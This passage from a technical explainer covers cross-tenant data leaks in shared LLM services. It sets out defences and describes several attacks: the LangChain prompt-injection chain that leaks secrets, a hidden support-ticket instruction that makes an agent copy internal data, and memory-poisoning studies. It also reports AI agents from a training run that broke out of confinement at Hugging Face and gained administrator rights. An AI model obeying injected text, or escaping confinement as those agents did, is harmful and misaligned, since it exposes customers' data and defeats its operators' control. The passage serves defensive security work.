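The confirmed losses came from systems other than the inference server. The intruder downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users, and some users' plan and balance details, from a system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already deprecated. They also accessed 18 customer agents on an older deployment outside the protected hardware and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs. Two more customers' API keys had appeared in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored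 Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

On 8 November, the intruder could also have watched requests as the compromised server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Confidential computing keeps the machine's operator out, but the intruder's code ran inside the protected environment, where the server has to decrypt prompts to answer them. The company does not report how many requests the server handled that day.

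NEAR AI replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline, patched every inference server and contacted the users whose data it knew the intruder had accessed. It published its account within about a day, compared with almost seven weeks at Cloudflare, though an account written that early may need correcting.

The 100 users' details, which had nothing to do with running a model, were exposed because an inference server could reach an old account system.

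### Weaknesses in the rented machines

Many inference companies rent their GPUs, so the safety of their customers' data also depends on how well the cloud company separates its tenants. From April to July 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis tested the security of 32 clusters from 25 cloud companies that specialise in AI. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers used only published flaws and configuration mistakes.

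The worst case was a cloud company that had its tenants share the software that assigns programs to machines, although that software's documentation advises against this. Other software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, and a management interface on every machine was exposed to the internet. The testers found three possible routes from one tenant to another. In an afternoon, they built an attack for one route and used it to run code inside a second tenant account, which they also controlled.

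Another tenant of that cluster was a company that sold access to open models through OpenRouter. An attacker in the cluster could have read prompts from the company's customers and perhaps also changed the replies before they reached those customers. If an attacker added commands to a reply, a coding agent that runs commands without asking would run them, even though the model had written something harmless.

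Another provider displayed each tenant's monitoring data separately, but the access key behind the display worked for every tenant's data. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency. The key mainly exposed data such as GPU use, project names and request counts, which are less sensitive than prompts but still show what a customer is working on and when.

At several providers, the testers escaped from a container, a lightweight way of separating programs that share one operating system, and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not test whether they could also break out of the virtual machine.

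SemiAnalysis doesn't name the companies behind the cross-tenant flaws, although it names Microsoft's Azure for running an outdated Nvidia driver in some of the tested environments. In every case, it either verified the fix or received written confirmation of it. Customers can't use these findings to choose a provider, and nobody can calculate an industry-wide failure rate from these individual cases.

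### When a framework mistakes output for its own objects

LangChain, an agent framework, had about 847 million downloads by December 2025. It saves its internal objects as dictionaries (lists of named values) marked with a reserved key, `lc`, and rebuilds the object when it loads a dictionary with that key. A dictionary from outside could contain the same key, and LangChain did not mark such dictionaries as ordinary data when saving them.

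Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, describes how a prompt injection could exploit this. Applied to the furniture retailer's assistant, the attack would go as follows:

1. The assistant retrieves a document that contains an attacker's instruction.
2. The model follows it and produces a reply whose metadata include a dictionary with the reserved key.
3. LangChain saves the reply, for example in a log or the message history.
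4. When LangChain loads the reply again, it treats the dictionary as one of its own objects and builds what the dictionary describes.
5. Some objects contact a web address as soon as LangChain builds them. The attacker chooses the address and has LangChain include a secret from the program's settings, such as a password or API key.

Step 2 involves the model, so training against prompt injection helps. But the secret never enters the model's input and need not appear in the answer, so an output filter would find nothing. In a shared service, the stolen key might also give access to every shop's document store.

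LangChain limits which kinds of object it will build, and most of the permitted ones are harmless. Cyata found a possible route to running code, but only if the application later used the rebuilt object in a certain way, so the main danger was leaked secrets.

LangChain's advisory lists 12 affected uses, including caches and message histories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the severity at 9.3 and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions of the core package. The developers also stopped the loader from reading secrets from the program's settings by default.

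### An agent that acts for the wrong user

Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server on 1 May 2025 that let AI assistants work with its customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol. A bug in the server could show one organisation's data to users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected, and lists tasks, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

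There was no attacker, and no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but Asana asked customers to delete anything they had received that was not theirs. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that the service stayed off until 17 June and that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. Asana blamed a mistake in its code, which its notice did not describe. Any assistant connected to the server could have passed on the wrong data while working normally.

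Agents can also misuse access that the software grants correctly. They often search documents using their own unrestricted accounts. If the support assistant looks up orders this way, the electronics shop can ask for one of the furniture retailer's orders and get it. Security engineers call this kind of agent a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

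The usual remedy is to restrict each action to what both the agent and the current user may do. With $P$ for a set of permitted actions,

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}}.$$

This rule would stop the electronics shop's request, but not an attack that researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated against Atlassian's connector in June 2025 (summarised in Willison, 2025). An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee asks an AI tool to deal with it. The tool uses the employee's access to follow the instructions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The permission check passes because the employee was allowed to read the data. To block the action, the system would also have to take account of who wrote the text that prompted it.

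### Instructions that wait in memory

A prompt injection normally ends with the session in which the agent reads it. But an agent with long-term memory may save the injected instruction as a fact about the user and retrieve it weeks later, when the document that contained it is no longer in the prompt.

Companies already try to exploit this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prepared prompt. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The counts do not show how often an assistant stored the instruction.

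*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack like this works. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked about, and could not see the memory or take part in the later conversation. A language model wrote and revised the hidden text until it reliably caused assistants to save a false memory. The same template worked with many documents and false memories. The attacker could also reword the memory to resemble likely future questions, much as an attacker does when planting an entry in a semantic cache.

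The test covered 700 combinations of document and false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions, so the risk at this stage depends heavily on the model. To study what happens after a memory is saved, the researchers planted memories directly in new sessions, including for models that rarely saved them.

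When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time in conversations, and up to 66% of the time in agent tasks related to the planted goal. Some of the defences tested reduced the number of false memories saved, but their protection varied between models and weakened when the attacker adapted.

A stored instruction has many chances to work. Let $i$ be the probability that the agent stores it, $r$ the probability that a later session retrieves it, and $u$ the probability that the agent then acts on it. If sessions are independent and nobody removes the entry, the probability of at least one success in $n$ sessions is

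$$i\left[1 - (1 - ru)^n\right].$$

With $i = 0.5$, $r = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the attack has a 5% chance of succeeding in a particular session, but a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 sessions. The real figure depends on the agent's tasks, because an instruction about invoices will rarely come up in sessions about something else.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced planted instructions through longer histories. They built 155 sequences of sessions in which an agent did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added the attacker's text to a single tool result. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to a specific memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

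The benchmark also shows why planted instructions are hard to remove from an agent's memory. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, which creates a second entry with the same content. Deleting the first entry leaves the second in place. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that memory settings that make an agent save and retrieve often help it with long tasks but also give an attacker more opportunities. It also says that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

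### Closing the ways in

**Safe formats** are the most complete remedy for pickle flaws. A loader that can produce only data cannot run a command, whoever sends the message. The software must not fall back to pickle, and model weights also need a data-only format. This defence was not enough for LangChain, because the framework built objects from saved dictionaries that contained no code. Developers therefore also have to mark outside data so that the loader cannot treat it as the program's own.

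**Authenticating internal messages** protects software that cannot stop using pickle immediately. In Nvidia's fix, the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects messages whose code is wrong. This keeps out strangers who find an open port. It does not stop an intruder who controls one of the servers, because that server holds the key, and it does not protect against a malicious weights file.

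**Sandboxing** limits what a program can access, so an attacker who takes it over gains less. An inference server doesn't need access to customer accounts, and blocking that access at NEAR AI might have protected the 100 users, though not the prompts on the server. Allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the last step of the LangChain attack.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI training run exploited weak confinement at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents uploaded a dataset description that made Hugging Face's processing machines run the agents' code. Within 13 hours, the agents had administrator rights on several clusters. Hugging Face had no rule on those clusters to reject containers with privileged access to the host.

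**Short-lived credentials tied to the user** address the confused deputy problem. The application gives the agent a token that covers one user and one task and expires within minutes. The order database can then refuse the electronics shop's request, and a token found in an old log is useless. An intruder on a running server could still collect new tokens as users arrive, but could not act for users who were absent. A token limited to one support ticket would help more against the support-ticket attack than one carrying all of the employee's rights.

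**Separate memory for each tenant** stops an instruction in the electronics shop's memory from reaching the retailer. The retailer's agent can still poison its own memory by reading a bad document, and if all the retailer's employees share that memory, one employee's mistake affects all of them. The application can reduce the risk by asking the user before it saves a lasting preference and recording which document each memory came from.

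### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The strictest designs assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, and limit what can happen when it does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
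2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It cannot call tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against a policy and blocks the call if it breaks a rule.

In the Atlassian example, the program might be "read the ticket, write a summary, show it to the employee". The ticket's text cannot add a step that fetches internal data, because the first model has already chosen the steps.

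CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. An operator would lose about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The loss will be larger for work where the next step depends on a document's contents, such as "follow the instructions in this email". Someone also has to write the policies, and users may stop reading approval requests if the policies produce too many.

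FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It labels every piece of data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything the agent derives from that data. The agent can hide an untrusted document from the planning model and pass it between tools unread. If the planning model does read it, the policy can block sensitive actions from then on. This is more flexible than a fixed program, but the policy may still block an action when the agent has to read untrusted text first.

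Neither design checks whether a document is true. If the retailer's agent has to pay an invoice and takes the account number from a forged one, every step follows the plan, and only a policy on who may receive payments would stop the transfer. The labels also protect later sessions only if the memory system stores them with each entry. If it drops them, the agent treats an instruction from a stranger's document as the user's own preference when it retrieves that entry a week later.

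## How do the layers fit together, and where do they fail together?

Caches, search filters, memory and tools all need the correct identity of the tenant that sent a request. Each layer then stops some leaks that the others would miss, but they can all fail at once if they rely on the same wrong identity.

### Two competing firms on one assistant

Suppose two construction firms, Alder and Birch, bid for the same contracts. Both use a document assistant from the same software company, which runs one model for all its customers. An Alder employee asks, "What did we bid for the harbour bridge?"

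1. The gateway verifies the employee's login token and reads the tenant and user from it. It ignores any tenant name in the request itself and rejects requests without a valid token.
2. The server computes a cache salt for Alder, so Birch's prompts cannot match Alder's stored keys and values.
3. The semantic cache searches only Alder's past answers.
4. The document store checks the employee's token and returns only passages that this employee may read.
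5. The agent framework loads memories saved for this employee at Alder.
6. If the assistant needs a tool, it gets a credential that covers this employee and task and expires within minutes.
7. Every log entry records the tenant.

For step 2, Sun and colleagues propose a value that also depends on the model and the provider:

$$n = \text{first 128 bits of } \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{tenant},\ \text{model},\ \text{provider},\ \text{policy version}).$$

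HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$. With a million tenants, the chance that any two get the same value is about $10^{-27}$.

A request must also keep its customer's identity when an error occurs. Sun and colleagues set up five gateways with a separate provider account for each of two customers, then made one account return errors. That customer's requests failed, as they should, and none of the gateways retried them through the other customer's account.

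Other software can lose the tenant's identity less noticeably. Aitherium's *The Silent Data Leak in Multi-Tenant AI* describes a default in the company's system that gave full operator access to any code that did not set a tenant. The safe default is to refuse requests that have no tenant set.

Data can also leak between tenants through a program's memory. Atlassian's *Tenant data isolation in Forge apps* (2026) warns that one running process can serve several customers, so data in a global variable can carry over from one customer's request to the next. If the assistant kept Alder's tool credential in such a variable, Birch's next request could use it.

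To estimate the cost of separation, Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, each preceded by a coding agent's public instructions. In their model, separating everything cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only the public instructions cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything. The software company could do the same with its standard instructions, provided they contain nothing secret.

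### Which layer stops what

The table applies the defences to Alder and Birch. The entries are inferences from how each defence works, and a dash means the defence does little or nothing.

| Failure | Separate caches | Filter enforced by the store | Memory checks in the server | Limited credentials and network access | Confidential computing | Leak tests and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
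| Birch guesses Alder's prompts from response times | Prevents | – | – | – | – | Detects |
| Birch plants an answer in the semantic cache | Prevents | – | – | – | – | Detects |
| A developer forgets the tenant filter in a search | – | Prevents | – | – | – | Detects |
| The server reads another request's leftover memory | – | – | Prevents | – | – | Detects |
| A supplier's document gives Alder a false fact | Limits | Limits | – | – | – | – |
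| A supplier's document contains hidden instructions | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | – |
| An intruder runs code in the inference server | – | – | – | Limits | – | Detects |
| The owner of the machine reads its memory | – | – | – | – | Prevents | – |
| The gateway labels a Birch employee as Alder | – | – | – | – | – | Detects |

"Prevents" applies only if the defence covers the particular fault. Block tags alone, for example, do not always do so. "Detects" means that a suitable test or alert could reveal the problem, possibly after data has leaked.

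For the supplier's documents, separate caches and filters keep the damage within Alder, but Alder's employees can still get a false answer.

The last row applies if every layer takes the tenant's name from the gateway. The cache, the store and the memory system would then all work correctly and still give Alder's data to Birch.

### Why three layers may be no better than one

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attempted leaks. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability

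$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If all the misses happen because the gateway supplied the wrong tenant, the same attempts get past every layer, and the combined rate is 10%.

Most systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that a shared fault defeats every layer at once, and let $m$ be the probability that one layer misses an attempt when there is no shared fault. With $k$ layers,

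$$P_{\text{all miss}} = c + (1-c)\,m^k .$$

The next table keeps each layer's own miss rate at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared fault.

| Probability of a shared fault | Missed by three layers | Missed by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a shared fault defeats all three layers in one attempt out of 100, they fail together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer that relies on the same identity hardly helps.

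The software company would gain more by having one layer check the employee's identity independently. The document store can verify the employee's original token, signed by the identity provider, instead of accepting the gateway's label. If the gateway mistakes a Birch employee for one from Alder, the token still names Birch, and the store refuses access to Alder's documents. Both checks would fail if the identity provider had registered the employee under the wrong firm.

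A gateway that merges its customers into one provider account creates the same kind of shared fault.

Percentages like these also hold only for a fixed mix of attempts. An attacker who finds the one method in a thousand that gets past all three layers can use it for every later attempt.

### What confidential computing hides

The software company probably rents its machines, so Alder and Birch also have to trust the cloud company that owns them. Confidential computing reduces that trust. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup that runs the serving software in a protected virtual machine. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. The protection extends to the GPU and the connections between GPUs, so it covers prompts, answers, the KV cache and the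 model's weights.

Customers need some way to know that their data is really going to such a machine. *Attestation* provides this:

1. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
2. The GPU produces a similar signed report.
3. Alder's program checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. If they match, Alder sends its prompt. If not, it sends nothing.

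The measurement shows which software is running, but not whether that software has bugs. A server with a known flaw can pass attestation as long as it runs the version Alder expected. The intruder at NEAR AI exploited a bug inside the protected environment, which let them watch confidential requests.

Confidential computing does not separate tenants who share one protected server either. If the two firms share a prefix cache there, Birch still gets a faster reply when it guesses Alder's prompt. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode restricts precise timers on the GPU to prevent timing leaks, but Birch does not need them because it times the reply on its own computer. Each firm still needs its own salt or its own protected server, which costs more.

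### What confidential computing costs

| GPU | Arrangement | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Smaller losses with larger batches and inputs | 4% to 8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| B200 | One GPU, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
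| B200 | Unpatched software, or long prompts with short answers | 30% to 40% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025). *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, with the overhead shrinking as batches and inputs grew. Its attestation software did not slow inference further.

The large losses on the B200 come mostly from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Encryption raises the overhead of each command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per decode step, each step took 2.41 times as long with encryption as without it. Recording the commands once and submitting them together reduced the ratio to 1.04. Operators should therefore measure the loss on their own setup instead of assuming it is 1% to 3%.

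Asad and Grunseid did not measure disaggregated serving, where the KV cache also moves between machines. Moving the cache between a GPU and ordinary memory could also be a problem, because the encrypted connection carried only about 10 GB a second. At that speed, loading the 1.6 GB that OPT-13B stores for 2,048 tokens would take 0.16 seconds. An A100 could recompute it in about the same time, and a B200 could do so faster. Newer models store much less per token, so they may still benefit from keeping old entries outside the GPU.

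### Tests that look for leaks

As the Cloudflare leak showed, a useful test has to check what the answer contains and not just the status code. The simplest method is to plant a unique marker in each tenant's data:

1. The tester adds a made-up fact to one of Alder's documents, such as "The site code for the harbour bridge is KTVQ-88213".
2. They ask for the code from an Alder account. The assistant should find it, because otherwise its absence from Birch's answers would prove nothing.
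3. They ask the same question from a Birch account, in several wordings and through every interface.
4. They search Birch's answers, retrieved passages and cached results for the code.

idvorkin-ai-tools' *Vector & Embedding Weaknesses* recommends a similar test between two tenants and also asks whether the retrieval logs would reveal the access afterwards. Checking the retrieved passages matters because the model may receive the code and not repeat it.

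Markers can go in prompts and saved memories too. Sun and colleagues suggest that an operator put one in its own protected prefix and check whether that prefix appears in a cache where it should not be.

Long prompts need separate tests. The tester finds the capacity of the KV cache and the model's maximum prompt length, then sends prompts just below and just above each limit. Each prompt contains one made-up fact near the beginning, another near the end, and a request for both. The server passes only if it returns both facts or a clear error.

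The tester looks for late writes by filling Alder's prompts with Alder's marker and cancelling those requests at random moments while Birch sends its own. A small KV cache makes the server reuse blocks sooner. Birch's answers should contain Birch's marker and never Alder's. A missing Birch marker matters even if no text from Alder appears, because a late write can damage an answer without revealing readable text.

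Passing these tests does not rule out rare faults. If each test has an independent probability $p$ of showing a leak, $n$ clean tests happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if 1,000 tests find no leaks, the leak rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks in a million similar requests. Tests are good at finding a missing filter because it causes a failure nearly every time. But rare timing faults can be missed, so they need checks that run on every real request.

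Operators can monitor for people probing the cache. Nvidia advises them to watch for enumeration, and a typical sign would be many prompts with the same long beginning and slightly different endings. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting such requests across accounts. But employees who fill in the same bid form all day produce a similar pattern, and monitoring for this pattern would miss an attacker who makes only one guess.

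### What official guidance covers

The best-known list of risks comes from OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes security advice. Its entry on document stores, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers leaks between tenants, embedding inversion and planted documents. It recommends stores that check permissions and keep detailed retrieval logs, but does not mention prefix, semantic or KV caches. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition moves this entry from eighth to ninth place without changing its scope.

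OWASP based three quarters of its risk ranking on a vote of practitioners and the rest on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Such databases probably undercount cross-tenant leaks, because a company that forgets a filter in its own application rarely files a public report.

OWASP's ranking does give more weight to what agents can do, with "excessive agency", which covers agents with too much access, rising from sixth place to third. OWASP also advises developers to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden part of a prompt, which is a good reason to keep secrets out of instructions that tenants share.

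A separate data security guide, which OWASP (2026) published in March, covers the failures between Alder and Birch more closely. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists the guide's 21 risks, including conversations that mix users' data, insecure vector stores and exposed agent credentials. *AI Data Protection in 2026*, a summary by the consultancy Elevate Consult, adds that KV caches should be partitioned and sessions tied to an authenticated identity. It also rules out sharing cached answers that contain retrieved or user-submitted text between users.

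SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. An unofficial guide, iasecref's *Vector DB*, applies it to vector stores. One control the guide lists, SC-4, requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. SC-4 was not written for language models, but it covers leaks through data left in GPU memory or through a shared cache.

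| Failure | OWASP's document store entry | OWASP's data guide | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search returns another tenant's documents | Named | Named | General access rules |
| Someone plants a false document | Named | Named | General integrity and monitoring rules |
| A prefix cache leaks through response times | Not mentioned | Covered, according to Elevate Consult | General rule on shared resources |
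| A semantic cache gives one user's answer to another | Not mentioned | Covered, according to Elevate Consult | General rule on shared resources |
| A serving bug mixes users' data | Not mentioned | The result is named | General rule on shared resources |

In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and agencies from other countries jointly published broader guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation in general terms, so an operator could follow them and still leave vLLM's cache salt unset. Operators also need the technical documentation for their own cache, store and gateway.

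### Where a small operator should start

For a small company that buys access to a model and builds the assistant itself, a sensible order would be:

1. **Take the tenant from the login and reject requests without one.** This costs little, and every other separation depends on it.
2. **Give each firm its own document namespace or database.** A forgotten filter in a shared index can expose every customer. With only two firms, two databases are affordable.
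3. **Turn off any semantic cache that customers share.** The company loses some savings but removes both a way to plant answers and a source of accidental leaks.
4. **Separate the provider's prompt cache.** The company can use one workspace or server-set cache key per firm, depending on the provider.
5. **Restrict tools and outgoing connections.** This limits the damage when a document with hidden instructions gets through.
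6. **Run the marker test before each release.** Two test accounts and a short script can catch mistakes in all the earlier steps.

If the provider offers no way to separate its cache, Nvidia suggests putting a unique session identifier early in the prompt. This works somewhat like a salt, but it can affect the answers. Sun and colleagues tested two such markers on local models, and successful tasks fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial on a commercial model found no such loss.

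A company that runs its own inference server should also keep its ports private and install security updates from the start, because an intruder on the server can bypass steps 2 to 4. Confidential computing can wait unless customers distrust the cloud provider.

### What changes for a large provider

A large provider needs the same basic separation, but its scale changes the order of the rest:

1. **Carry the tenant's identity through every route, including retries and fallbacks.** A large service has many routes, and one that drops the identity can merge thousands of customers.
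2. **Check memory ownership and completeness on every request.** Tests before launch will miss some rare faults.
3. **Isolate the inference servers.** They should load only safe data formats and have no access to account systems, since one flaw in popular serving software can affect the whole fleet.
4. **Test long and cancelled prompts after every configuration change.** Such a change can alter the size of the KV cache.
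5. **Offer customers enough separate cache domains.** Without them, a large gateway has to pool its customers.
6. **Share public instructions, but nothing after them.** On a large service, this recovers most of the savings that full separation would lose.
7. **Offer confidential computing to customers who need it.** It protects them from the machine's operator, at a cost the provider can measure in advance.

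The provider should also record which requests used each memory block, without storing their text, so that after a leak it can notify the customers whose data was exposed.
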